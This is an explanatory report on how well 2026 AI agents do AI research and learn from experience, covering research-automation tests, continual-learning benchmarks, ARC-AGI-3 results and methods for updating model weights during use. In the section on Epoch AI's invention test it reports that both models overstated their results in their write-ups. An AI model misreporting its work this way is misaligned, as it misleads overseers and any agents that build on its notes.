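### Attempts at invention

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well agents do research on how models learn. In July, METR gave six models a task with an exact score, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Since May 2024, human volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 successive improvements. METR started the models from a record set in March 2026 and let each run spend up to $10,000.

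The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The human improvements had averaged a little over 4% each, although the early ones were probably easier to find. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1% speedup takes about $2,500 of human labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

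*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test of the circularity objection. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had never seen. After the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

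Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much of their work was original. Even with that advantage, neither fully solved the task.

These results are evidence that the models of autumn 2026 were poor at inventing when working alone, but weaker evidence about what a whole laboratory of agents could do. Epoch AI compared the models' work with an idea that had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same brief and budget would probably have missed that idea too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and count how many matched the original. But both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious problem for the plan of sharing notes, because if one agent records a failed idea as a success, ten thousand others may build on it.

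Some research questions have no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but in both cases being able to build and run everything the research required was not enough to produce work that experts would accept.

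### Whether research agents learn from research

The circularity objection assumes that agents don't get better at research by doing it, and that good research requires them to. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both points. The researchers gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. The agent had 30 minutes per problem. It could run any number of experiments in that time and had to choose one final solution, which the researchers scored on hidden data.

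Each agent worked through the series both with and without access to its conversation, files and results from earlier problems. The weights stayed fixed, so the difference between the two scores is a learning gain that comes entirely from stored text and code.

Qin and colleagues measured the gain in the first solution, in the final solution, and in the search as a whole. For the search they used the average

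A = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

Here B is the time allowed and r(t) is the score of the best solution the agent has found by time t. An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 3 minutes and never improves on it averages 72 over the half hour. One that reaches 80 after 15 minutes averages 40, although both finish with the same score. The table shows how many points each agent gained by keeping its experience.

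| Agent | Search as a whole | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. After a quarter of the time, agents with experience were ahead by 24 points on average, but by the end they were ahead by only 1.2. The smaller gains in the search column are also uncertain because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated some with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain varied by up to 7 points.

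The experienced agents were ahead mainly because they got started sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution about nine minutes earlier when it could reuse its old work. Once Qin and colleagues controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, the advantage disappeared for every agent. The agents had learned to set up a problem quickly but hadn't become better at improving a solution, which is closer to what people mean by becoming a better researcher.

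In a separate experiment on forecasting for energy systems, the agents started every problem afresh and received only short cards they had written about earlier experiments. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it might fail. Some agents received cards from related problems, some from unrelated ones, and some none. The agents could keep lessons more easily than they could tell when those lessons applied. For three of the four models whose results Qin and colleagues describe, relevant cards led to a better first solution than irrelevant ones but a less efficient search. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, irrelevant cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones. In one case, a very specific card made Sonnet stick to a weaker type of forecasting model.

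This supports the objection's claim that present agents learn little about research from doing it. It is also evidence that they don't need to, at least for work like this, since agents that forgot everything did almost as well as those that remembered. However, the problems were short and had clear scores, so an agent could make up for lost experience within the half hour. A search for a new learning algorithm would take months, and an agent that forgot its earlier work could not redo it every day. Qin and colleagues suggest trying series of hundreds of problems, and problems that take much longer, which would show whether forgetting does more harm in longer projects.

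### Engineering and invention

The acceleration METR measured and the failures in these experiments involve different kinds of work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and in engineering it needs only the goal and can work out the method itself, but it remains far behind people at judging which goals to pursue. There is strong evidence that AI accelerates well-specified engineering, including running experiments that people have chosen. Evidence on whether AI can find a new learning algorithm is much scarcer and mostly discouraging.

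How much this matters depends on what continual learning still needs. If Amodei is right that existing methods are nearly enough, the remaining work is largely engineering, such as building longer contexts, practice tasks and better tools for keeping notes. AI is already speeding up this kind of work.

If models need a new algorithm and someone has already thought of it, AI agents could help close the gap sooner without inventing anything. Sutton and Javed's method, for example, has not yet been tested in a large language model. Agents could write the code for that test, look for faults and run hundreds of small versions. But Javed thinks the method would require training a large model from scratch, and agents couldn't supply the computing power for that.

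If nobody has had the right idea yet, the acceleration at Anthropic is a much poorer guide. The most encouraging sign is a footnote to Pachocki's post, in which OpenAI credits AI with "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. OpenAI hasn't said what those contributions were, so they could be anything from well-chosen settings to a new way of learning.

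## What tests of learning from experience show

If tests showed the continual learning gap shrinking from one model to the next, forecasters would have less need to guess whether anyone has had the right idea for closing it. Most of the tests that might show this date from 2026. They show that current agents do learn from experience, and that in short games most leading models improve more than the average person. No published test has yet followed an agent through months of real work, where Patel and others see the gap.

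### Scores and learning

Suppose the wholesaler tries out two agents. Agent A gets 90% of invoices right in its first week and 90% in its tenth. Agent B starts at 50% and reaches 70%. The manager should keep A, but only B improved, which may mean it learned from experience. An ordinary benchmark would show only that A is better, because it has the model start every task from scratch.

B's improvement doesn't prove learning either, since the later invoices may have been easier. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) recommends running each agent through the same tasks with and without its earlier experience, as Qin and colleagues did with research agents. The learning gain is the difference between the two scores, so easy invoices don't affect it because they raise both scores equally.

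The comparison works only if the tasks contain something to learn. Asawa gives the example of problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Solving one problem doesn't help much with the next, so even an excellent learner would show almost no gain. A useful series needs a hidden pattern that runs through many tasks, feedback that reveals it, and enough novelty that a model can't have learned the pattern in training. The pallet rule at the wholesaler would qualify because it applies to hundreds of invoices, a wrong conversion brings a correction, and nobody has published the rule.

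### A quarter of the available room

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) applies these principles in six series of tasks: fixing software, finding free radio channels, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker against an opponent with bad habits, and forecasting furniture sales. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

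In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the columns obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats. The agent must then work out which of its beliefs are out of date and keep the rest.

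To compare systems that start at different levels, Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain by the room it had left to improve:

G = (S₁ − S₀) / (Sₘₐₓ − S₀)

S₁ is the average score with experience, S₀ is the same system's score when researchers reset it after every task, and Sₘₐₓ is the highest score the task allows. Suppose a weak model without experience needs 12 of its 15 queries, which saves 20% of them, and with experience it needs 9, which saves 40%. A strong model goes from 4 queries to 3, so its score rises from 73.3% to 80%. If the highest possible score is 100%, then

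weak model: (40 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 25%

strong model: (80 − 73.3) / (100 − 73.3) = 25%

The weak model gained three times as many points as the strong model, but experience cut each model's queries by a quarter, which the normalized gain reflects. However, errors in the scores affect the normalized gain more for strong models. A two-point error in the score with experience would change the weak model's normalized gain by 2.5 percentage points and the strong model's by 7.5.

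Of the 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested, the best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the context. It achieved a normalized gain of 25.4%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Systems with a dedicated memory mostly did worse. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost $62.80 a run. The same model with its history left in the context gained 20.1% and cost $18.40. Giving Sonnet a notepad instead of the full history cut its gain to 18.2%. Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did about as well as plain in-context learning.

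These results count against the memory systems of early 2026 on series of 12 to 120 tasks, but they don't show that plain context would do better over a year. Asawa points out that the series may have been too short to expose the limits of plain context. The coding agent at the wholesaler had filled its context by Monday afternoon and then needed some way to choose what to keep. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that updates its weights.

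The average hides large differences between subjects. Sonnet learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all in poker, software and the patient studies. On the database, much of its gain came from avoiding the complete failures that were common when it had no memory. Some agents had the evidence they needed but misused it. After feedback on one sales forecast, an agent concluded that its forecast was too high and lowered its figures. When further feedback suggested that it had lowered them too far, it returned to the original overestimate instead of trying a figure in between. Another agent had useful definitions in its notepad but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

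More capable models were not reliably better learners. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of the two Google models tested, gained 16.4% with plain context, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. If this pattern held generally, forecasters couldn't assume that rising ability alone would close the gap. But the results cover only a handful of models, all now several generations old, and have wide margins of error.

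The formula behind the 25.4% figure compares each system with the highest possible score, which a person might not reach either, so the figure doesn't mean the system learned a quarter of what a person would have. In late November 2026, the test's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, listed human results for some of the tasks as still in preparation. It included the same 12 systems as the June paper, although the page's other leaderboards already had models released in November. In its slightly revised figures, the best gain was 24.1%, which Claude Code matched. When both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 22.4% and plain context gained 18.9%, so the case against dedicated memory is weaker than it looked in June.

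### Climbing a five-level ladder

The *Continual Learning Exam* of October 2026 comes closer to real work. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same job. In one task, the agent joins a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It lists the bug fixes that have appeared since, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, and prepares the result for security approval. Finally, it writes a notice to customers about chips the firm has already sold.

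An agent advances to the next level only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. If it fails a level, it also fails all the remaining ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise and resubmit once after a failure. The median system's pass rate fell from 62.5% on the first level to 8.3% on the fifth.

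That fall looks like a failure to build on experience, but the rules would produce one anyway. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and has a 75% chance of passing whichever level it reaches. Its expected results are

tasks finished: 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

levels cleared: (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46%

Opus 5's results were close to these. It may still have learned a good deal, because the checklists get longer at each level and later assignments draw on earlier ones, so keeping a steady pass rate could require learning. It may also have got furthest on the easier tasks. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

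The effect of feedback is also hard to interpret. In a separate run, agents had one attempt per level and were not told why they failed. When they were told which part of the checklist they had failed and could resubmit, the median system cleared 5.3 percentage points more levels. Sonnet 5 improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, while Opus 5 rose from 42.2% to 47.7%. But a second attempt would tend to raise scores even if the agents learned nothing from the feedback. One system did slightly worse with the extra attempt, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

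Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much agents benefit from what they retain would require another comparison, with the harness reset before each task. Until someone runs that comparison, the exam is best read as a test of long professional assignments in which learning helps by an unknown amount. Changing the harness made about twice as much difference as feedback did. With feedback, six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. Better memory might explain some of that gap, but a harness also affects how well an agent uses files and tools.

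### Games with hidden rules

Learning is easier to distinguish from prior ability when prior knowledge is useless or misleading. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games invented for this purpose. In one, working hard doesn't lead to promotion but stealing a colleague's lunch does. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. Players know the goal and the available actions but must discover the rules. They play each of the five hardest games ten times and the others five times.

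Li and colleagues put every score on a scale where 100 is usually the best known or provable result. They define the learning gain as

gain = average of the last k rounds − average of the first k rounds

where k is 2 for a five-round game and 3 for a ten-round game. The peak score is a player's best round. For each agent, the researchers average the peaks from three separate trials. All eleven models in the table used the same harness, OpenCode.

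| Player | Peak score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | +9.2 |
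| Best person in each game | 84.3 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | +10.4 |

The evidence of learning is good here. When Li and colleagues ran three of the models in a simpler set-up that discarded everything between rounds, their scores changed by +0.3, −0.1 and −5.1 points. The games don't get easier with repetition, so agents that improve by 20 points must be using what happened in earlier rounds. But the gain isn't adjusted for how much room a model has to improve, which puts models that start with high scores at a disadvantage.

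Learn2Play also partly supports the finding that full records can work better than condensed ones. With Kimi K3, an agent that reread its complete history did better on every measure than agents that had condensed theirs into lessons or workflows. With Opus 5, the results were mixed, and a method that stored short lessons had a slightly higher gain. Condensing can do harm when the agent draws the wrong lesson. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent failed at a single combination and wrote itself a rule against a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked.

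Half the games change their surface details from round to round while the rules stay the same, so the king may have the same tastes but a new menu. This matters at work, where a lesson about one supplier is much more useful if it also applies to the next. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points a round when a game stayed identical and by 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some of the weaker agents remembered that the third dish on the menu had succeeded, but they had not worked out why.

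### The people in the comparison

Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each game. The best agents matched or exceeded the top players' learning gain, but none reached those players' peak score of 84.3. Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, came closest, with a peak of 81.8 and a gain of 27.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to people's greater willingness to try new strategies.

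The way the researchers chose the top players could explain much of why those players scored so high. For each game, they picked the student with the highest peak, so the "best person" in the table is up to 20 different people, each chosen after the results were known. A student's peak can reflect luck as well as skill. Suppose 25 students were equally good at a game and their peaks varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points around the true average of 43.6. The highest of the 25 peaks would be expected to fall about two standard deviations above the average, at roughly 83. Real students differ in skill, and the researchers don't report the actual spread, but the calculation shows how much selection alone can raise a score. Selection didn't raise the agents' scores in this way, because the researchers averaged their three peaks.

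Selection probably also raised the top players' learning gain. A player's best round tends to come after some practice, so choosing players by their best round favours those who improved. The average student gained 10.4 points, less than half the top players' gain. Ten of the eleven models beat the average student on both measures.

The average student may be too low a standard, though. The organisers paid everyone for taking part and gave bonuses only for the highest scores, and some players seem to have lost interest. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, one of the two best players ran 40 tests in the first round, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. The students also couldn't use code, whereas agents wrote programs to work out the rules. An accounts clerk with a salary, a spreadsheet and a manager might do much better than a student paid a small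 sum to take part, even if the clerk wouldn't rank first among 25 people.

People and agents seemed to play differently. On the games that stayed the same, the top three people repeated fewer of their previous actions than a group of agents built on Opus 5. After a bad round, the people set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. This fits the exploration explanation, but the human figure comes from only 39 bad rounds by players chosen for their high peak scores, who will naturally have set more personal bests.

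### An answer or a method

Agents in the games learn by trial and error, but at the wholesaler much of the learning would come from a person, and how much that person explains makes a large difference. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models a computation on one example and tested them on another. When the lesson included an explanation and working code, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems. Given only the correct answer, it solved 6%, three other models solved none, and GPT-5.4 did best at 34%.

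A manager correcting an invoice agent might explain the method ("this supplier ships 48 boxes to a pallet, so multiply") or give only the answer ("should be 960"). A good clerk could probably work out the rule from a few corrected totals. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested were mostly poor at reconstructing a method, at least from a single example. They did far better when given a method to carry out, although two of the seven still failed more than half the problems. Notes and skills are therefore much more useful once someone has supplied the method, which supports the earlier suspicion that a person who keeps correcting an agent's instructions is doing much of the learning.

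The same researchers tested whether solving mysteries makes an agent better at solving them. The agent asks up to 20 questions to uncover the explanation behind a strange story. After six stories with steadily fewer hints, it tries a seventh with none, and the researchers compare its score with that of an attempt made without the first six. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved with experience, from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the highest final score, 44.4, but its gain of 2.8 points could be due to chance.

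These results match the finding in Continual Learning Bench that a strong performer need not be a strong learner. They fit less well with the large gains in Learn2Play. Cheng and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026 and earlier, so later models may be better. The tasks also differ. Playing the same game ten times gives an agent direct evidence about that game, while six solved mysteries offer only a general lesson about how to ask questions. Qin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in research agents, which set up related problems faster with experience but hardly improved their final solutions.

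Cheng and colleagues also had models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. One, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, finished with a $495 profit, but averaged over the year it was down $10 because it began to do well only late in the year. An employer would care about those months of losses, which a final score wouldn't show.

### One steep rise

Scores on only one test of learning have risen as sharply as scores on the ordinary benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into an unfamiliar visual game with no instructions, so the agent must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1%.

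| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The two lowest scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Alberto added the next two in the summer in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and observed that models would master the test by the end of the year if the line continued. GPT-6 Astra did so in September. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December. The winner of the accompanying competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline, so the ability isn't limited to the largest companies' models.

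AI compares better with humans here than in Learn2Play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts how many actions a player needs to finish each level. It compares Astra with about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, which if anything makes it harder to beat.

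This result weakens but doesn't refute Patel's claim that models need far more experience than people. Astra needed less experience than people in these games, but it could think for a long time between actions. It also already had enormous general training, though the designers tried to make outside knowledge useless.

The two scores for Astra also show how much performance depends on memory within a single game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. At the same level of reasoning effort, these changes raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Agents in several of the other tests also did worse when they had to reduce their experience to notes.

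It is harder to say how much of the rise from 0.43% comes from better learning, because ARC Prize didn't run each model with and without its earlier experience of a game. Reading the grid of coloured squares more accurately would also raise scores, and so would better planning. Li and colleagues avoided pictures for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra did well on their text games but was not exceptional. Still, no model could know the ARC Prize games in advance, so a near-perfect score requires learning the rules during play. Another reason to take the jump seriously is that, as The Decoder points out, an earlier version of the test showed the arrival of reasoning models when other benchmarks had already stopped being informative.

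The gap has therefore narrowed very quickly for one kind of learning, in which an agent learns how a small, consistent world works in a single session. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The clerk's job has neither, since her manager changes his mind and suppliers invent new discounts. She also has to remember in November what she learned in March.

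### The missing trend line

Ordinary benchmarks have longer records. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

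The scores of 97.6% in mathematics and 25.4% on Continual Learning Bench don't show that learning is far behind, because they measure different things. The first is the share of problems solved, while the second is the share of possible improvement that experience produced. The 25.4% also belongs to a model from February 2026, and nobody has published a comparable result for Astra or Fable 5.2. Models' ability to learn from experience may not have improved since then, or it may have improved as fast as their mathematics.

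Comparing related models in Learn2Play gives the closest thing to a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 under the same harness. Opus 5 gained 21.3 and Opus 5.5 gained 23.0. Gemini's gain fell from 19.8 points for 3.5 Flash to 10.7 for 3.7 Flash. Gains rose in two of the three families, which is weak evidence that the gap will close as models get better, but two models per family are too few to estimate a rate.

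Results from different tests can't be combined into one longer trend, because each test measures something different. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents build up skills over series of 100 tasks and compares the results with doing each task independently. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents practise two basic tasks and then attempt a harder one. AgentCL tests memory and the ability to combine earlier lessons in coding, research and language reasoning, according to Qin and colleagues. A gain of 25 points on one test could be easier or harder to achieve than the same gain on another.

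Even a single test repeated every few months would need care. Moving Opus 5 from the OpenCode harness to Claude Code raised its gain in Learn2Play from 21.3 to 27.1 points, a bigger change than the upgrade to Opus 5.5 brought. Researchers who want to know whether models are becoming better learners should therefore keep the harness the same, while an employer, who cares about the whole product, would want the best harness available at the time. As models improve, they will also do better on the first attempt, which leaves less to learn and makes the normalized gain less precise. Test designers will have to keep creating harder material, and each time they replace it, the new scores will no longer be directly comparable with the old ones.

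Researchers could recover some of the missing history by running older models through Learn2Play now, since developers have published the weights of many of them. The results would show how those models would have done in 2024 or 2025, and whether today's gains came gradually or all at once.

To measure learning over a longer period, a proper comparison with Patel's video editor would follow an agent and a new employee for six months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5's successor after only three months, so most users would have stopped using the tested model by the time such a study ended.

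## Whether updating a model's weights in use can be made to work at scale

The agents in those tests mostly learned by keeping text in their context or notes. If text can't hold everything an agent needs to learn on a job, some of it will have to go into the weights. Researchers have found several ways to do this in small models without much damage to old abilities. Nobody has yet shown that any of them works in a model the size of GPT-6, over hundreds of updates, at a price a small firm could pay.

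### Why retraining overwrites

Suppose the wholesaler retrains its agent every night on the day's corrected invoices. Because this data contains no tax questions, training adjusts the weights used for both jobs to suit only the invoices, and these small changes add up over many nights.

Researchers have long had three remedies. Replay mixes examples of old work into the new training data, but someone has to store the examples, and the store grows with every task. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that old tasks depend on:

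loss = L + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L is the error on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i before retraining, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. After many tasks, most weights matter to at least one old task, so few can change freely to learn new ones.

Developers can also add capacity by keeping the old weights fixed and training new ones beside them. The most popular version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works well for changing a few recipes but would take far too many notes to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

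In May 2026, Andrew Lampinen argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field had concentrated on the wrong problems because it studied small networks. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights, so the changes interfere less with each other. The benefit of broad initial training also grows with network size. The remaining forgetting is often strongest in the output layer, while earlier layers keep much of the old knowledge. Lampinen adds that standard techniques in language models already reduce loss of plasticity, the problem that continual backpropagation addresses. He thinks researchers should now focus more on making what a model learns from one task help it with later, different tasks.

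His argument is a good reason not to apply the alarming results from 1989 directly to today's models. But it doesn't settle how much a large model would forget under frequent updates, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Methods published since the start of 2025 provide more direct evidence.

### Learning while reading

Titans, a design from Google, adds a small neural network to a language model as a memory. The memory's weights change while the model reads, and the rest of the model stays fixed. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) based the design on the observation that people remember surprising events better than expected ones.

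For each token, the model produces a key and a value, which one can loosely think of as a supplier's name and the unit it bills in. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and its squared error is ℓ. If the error would change steeply with the memory's weights, the token counts as surprising. In slightly altered notation, the update is

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − λₜ∇ℓₜ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights and S for the change that surprise produces. The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the surprise at the current token, and λ sets how strongly it affects the memory. The momentum term, η, carries recent surprise forward, which helps because the words after a surprise often matter too. For example, "This supplier bills by the pallet" may be surprising, and the number of boxes in the next sentence may be less surprising but equally worth storing. If η is 0.9, a surprise still has about a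 third of its original effect ten tokens later.

The forgetting term, α, erases a fraction of the memory at each step to make room. If α stayed at 0.01, half of any memory would be erased within 69 tokens, so the model has to keep α close to zero for anything it will need later. The model learns how to set α, η and λ for each token during its original training.

Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans by hiding a piece of information in a long, irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the best version found it 95 to 98% of the time, depending on the type of information. Mamba2, an earlier design that also compresses what it reads into a memory of fixed size, found it at most about 5% of the time. On a harder test of long documents, removing the forgetting term from the memory network lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing the momentum term lowered it to 87.1%. The largest model in the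 paper had 760 million parameters.

A company probably couldn't add such a memory to an existing model without changing the rest of the model. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a smaller reimplementation, found that updating the memory produced no meaningful learning during use if the rest of the model had stayed frozen.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do without a separate memory. Test-time training means training a model on the text it is reading while it is in use. Their model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one before it sees it, and then takes one training step to reduce its average error:

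Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

W stands for the weights that change, b for the number of tokens in the batch, and η for the step size. The model updates W after each batch and reads the next batch with the new weights. With batches of 1,000 tokens, a document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens, and it can use anything earlier only through what the weights have stored. To protect old knowledge, only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that stores what the model knew before.

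"End-to-end" means that developers train the model for the updates it will make in use. Tandon and colleagues run those updates during training and adjust the starting weights so that the model predicts text well after updating them. In ordinary training, the weights are adjusted to predict text well as they stand. In a small trial, a model without this preparation gained little from updating itself, while a prepared one did almost as well as a model that could look back at all the earlier text.

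In the largest experiment by Tandon and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model that updated its weights in use predicted text at 128,000 tokens slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But when they hid a passkey in a text of that length, the model using their method found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard transformer. The updates kept what helps to predict the text in general and lost exact details. At the wholesaler, such an agent might learn what a supplier's invoices usually look like but not the total on last Tuesday's. The clerk also forgets totals and looks them up, so this is a reason to combine weight updates with notes and files.

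These updates normally last for one document. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes memories of this kind as specific to a single sequence of text, while the pretrained weights stay fixed. The updates therefore work more like a compressed context than like a month of experience. A harness could save the changed weights overnight and reload them, but neither experiment shows whether they would still be useful after hundreds of documents.

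A July 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counted 87 papers on updating weights during use. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates only a small set of weights, because changing a whole large model while it reads takes too much computation. *Select-TTT* (Wu and Guo, 2026) found that an existing method stored every passage with equal strength, so irrelevant text diluted the relevant text. Its version stores passages more strongly when they are relevant to the user's question. That works well when the question is already known, but the invoice agent has to decide on Monday what to store for questions nobody will ask until Friday.

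### Fast and slow weights

In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token and the weights never change in use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, fill the space between these extremes with blocks of weights that update at different rates. A block adds up the corrections from C tokens and then applies them all at once:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η Σ (gradients from the last C tokens), when t is a multiple of C

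θₜ = θₜ₋₁ at every other token

A block with a C of 500 might adapt to the supplier whose invoices the agent is checking now. One with a C of 50,000 changes a hundred times less often, and its changes reflect what many suppliers have in common. If the fast block overwrites a lesson, a slower block may still hold it, and training can restore it to the fast one. Google's Hope architecture combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also learns how to write to its own memory.

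In one experiment, Behrouz and colleagues had a model learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context and translate them into English. They adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models by making some of its fixed layers updatable. The unadapted model translated fairly well when it studied one language at a time, but when it studied both in sequence, its scores fell almost to their level without any lessons. Each extra level of updatable blocks reduced this drop, and with three extra levels the model almost matched the unadapted model's scores on each language studied separately.

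This is evidence that slower-updating blocks can preserve what the context loses. But the test covered only two languages, and a working agent would have to retain a new lesson almost every day.

The largest Hope model that Google trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters. It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer of the same size. It was much worse than the transformer at finding exact information. Hope picked the right item from several similar ones in a 16,000-token text 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the transformer. Google also adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on another 15 billion tokens. That model learned to sort customers' questions into a growing list of categories more accurately than in-context learning or elastic weight consolidation did.

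*Introducing Nested Learning*, Google's announcement (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), said the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. But the paper itself states that forgetting is not solved in general and treats it as a natural result of compressing experience into a limited number of weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication *Transformer* that Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less.

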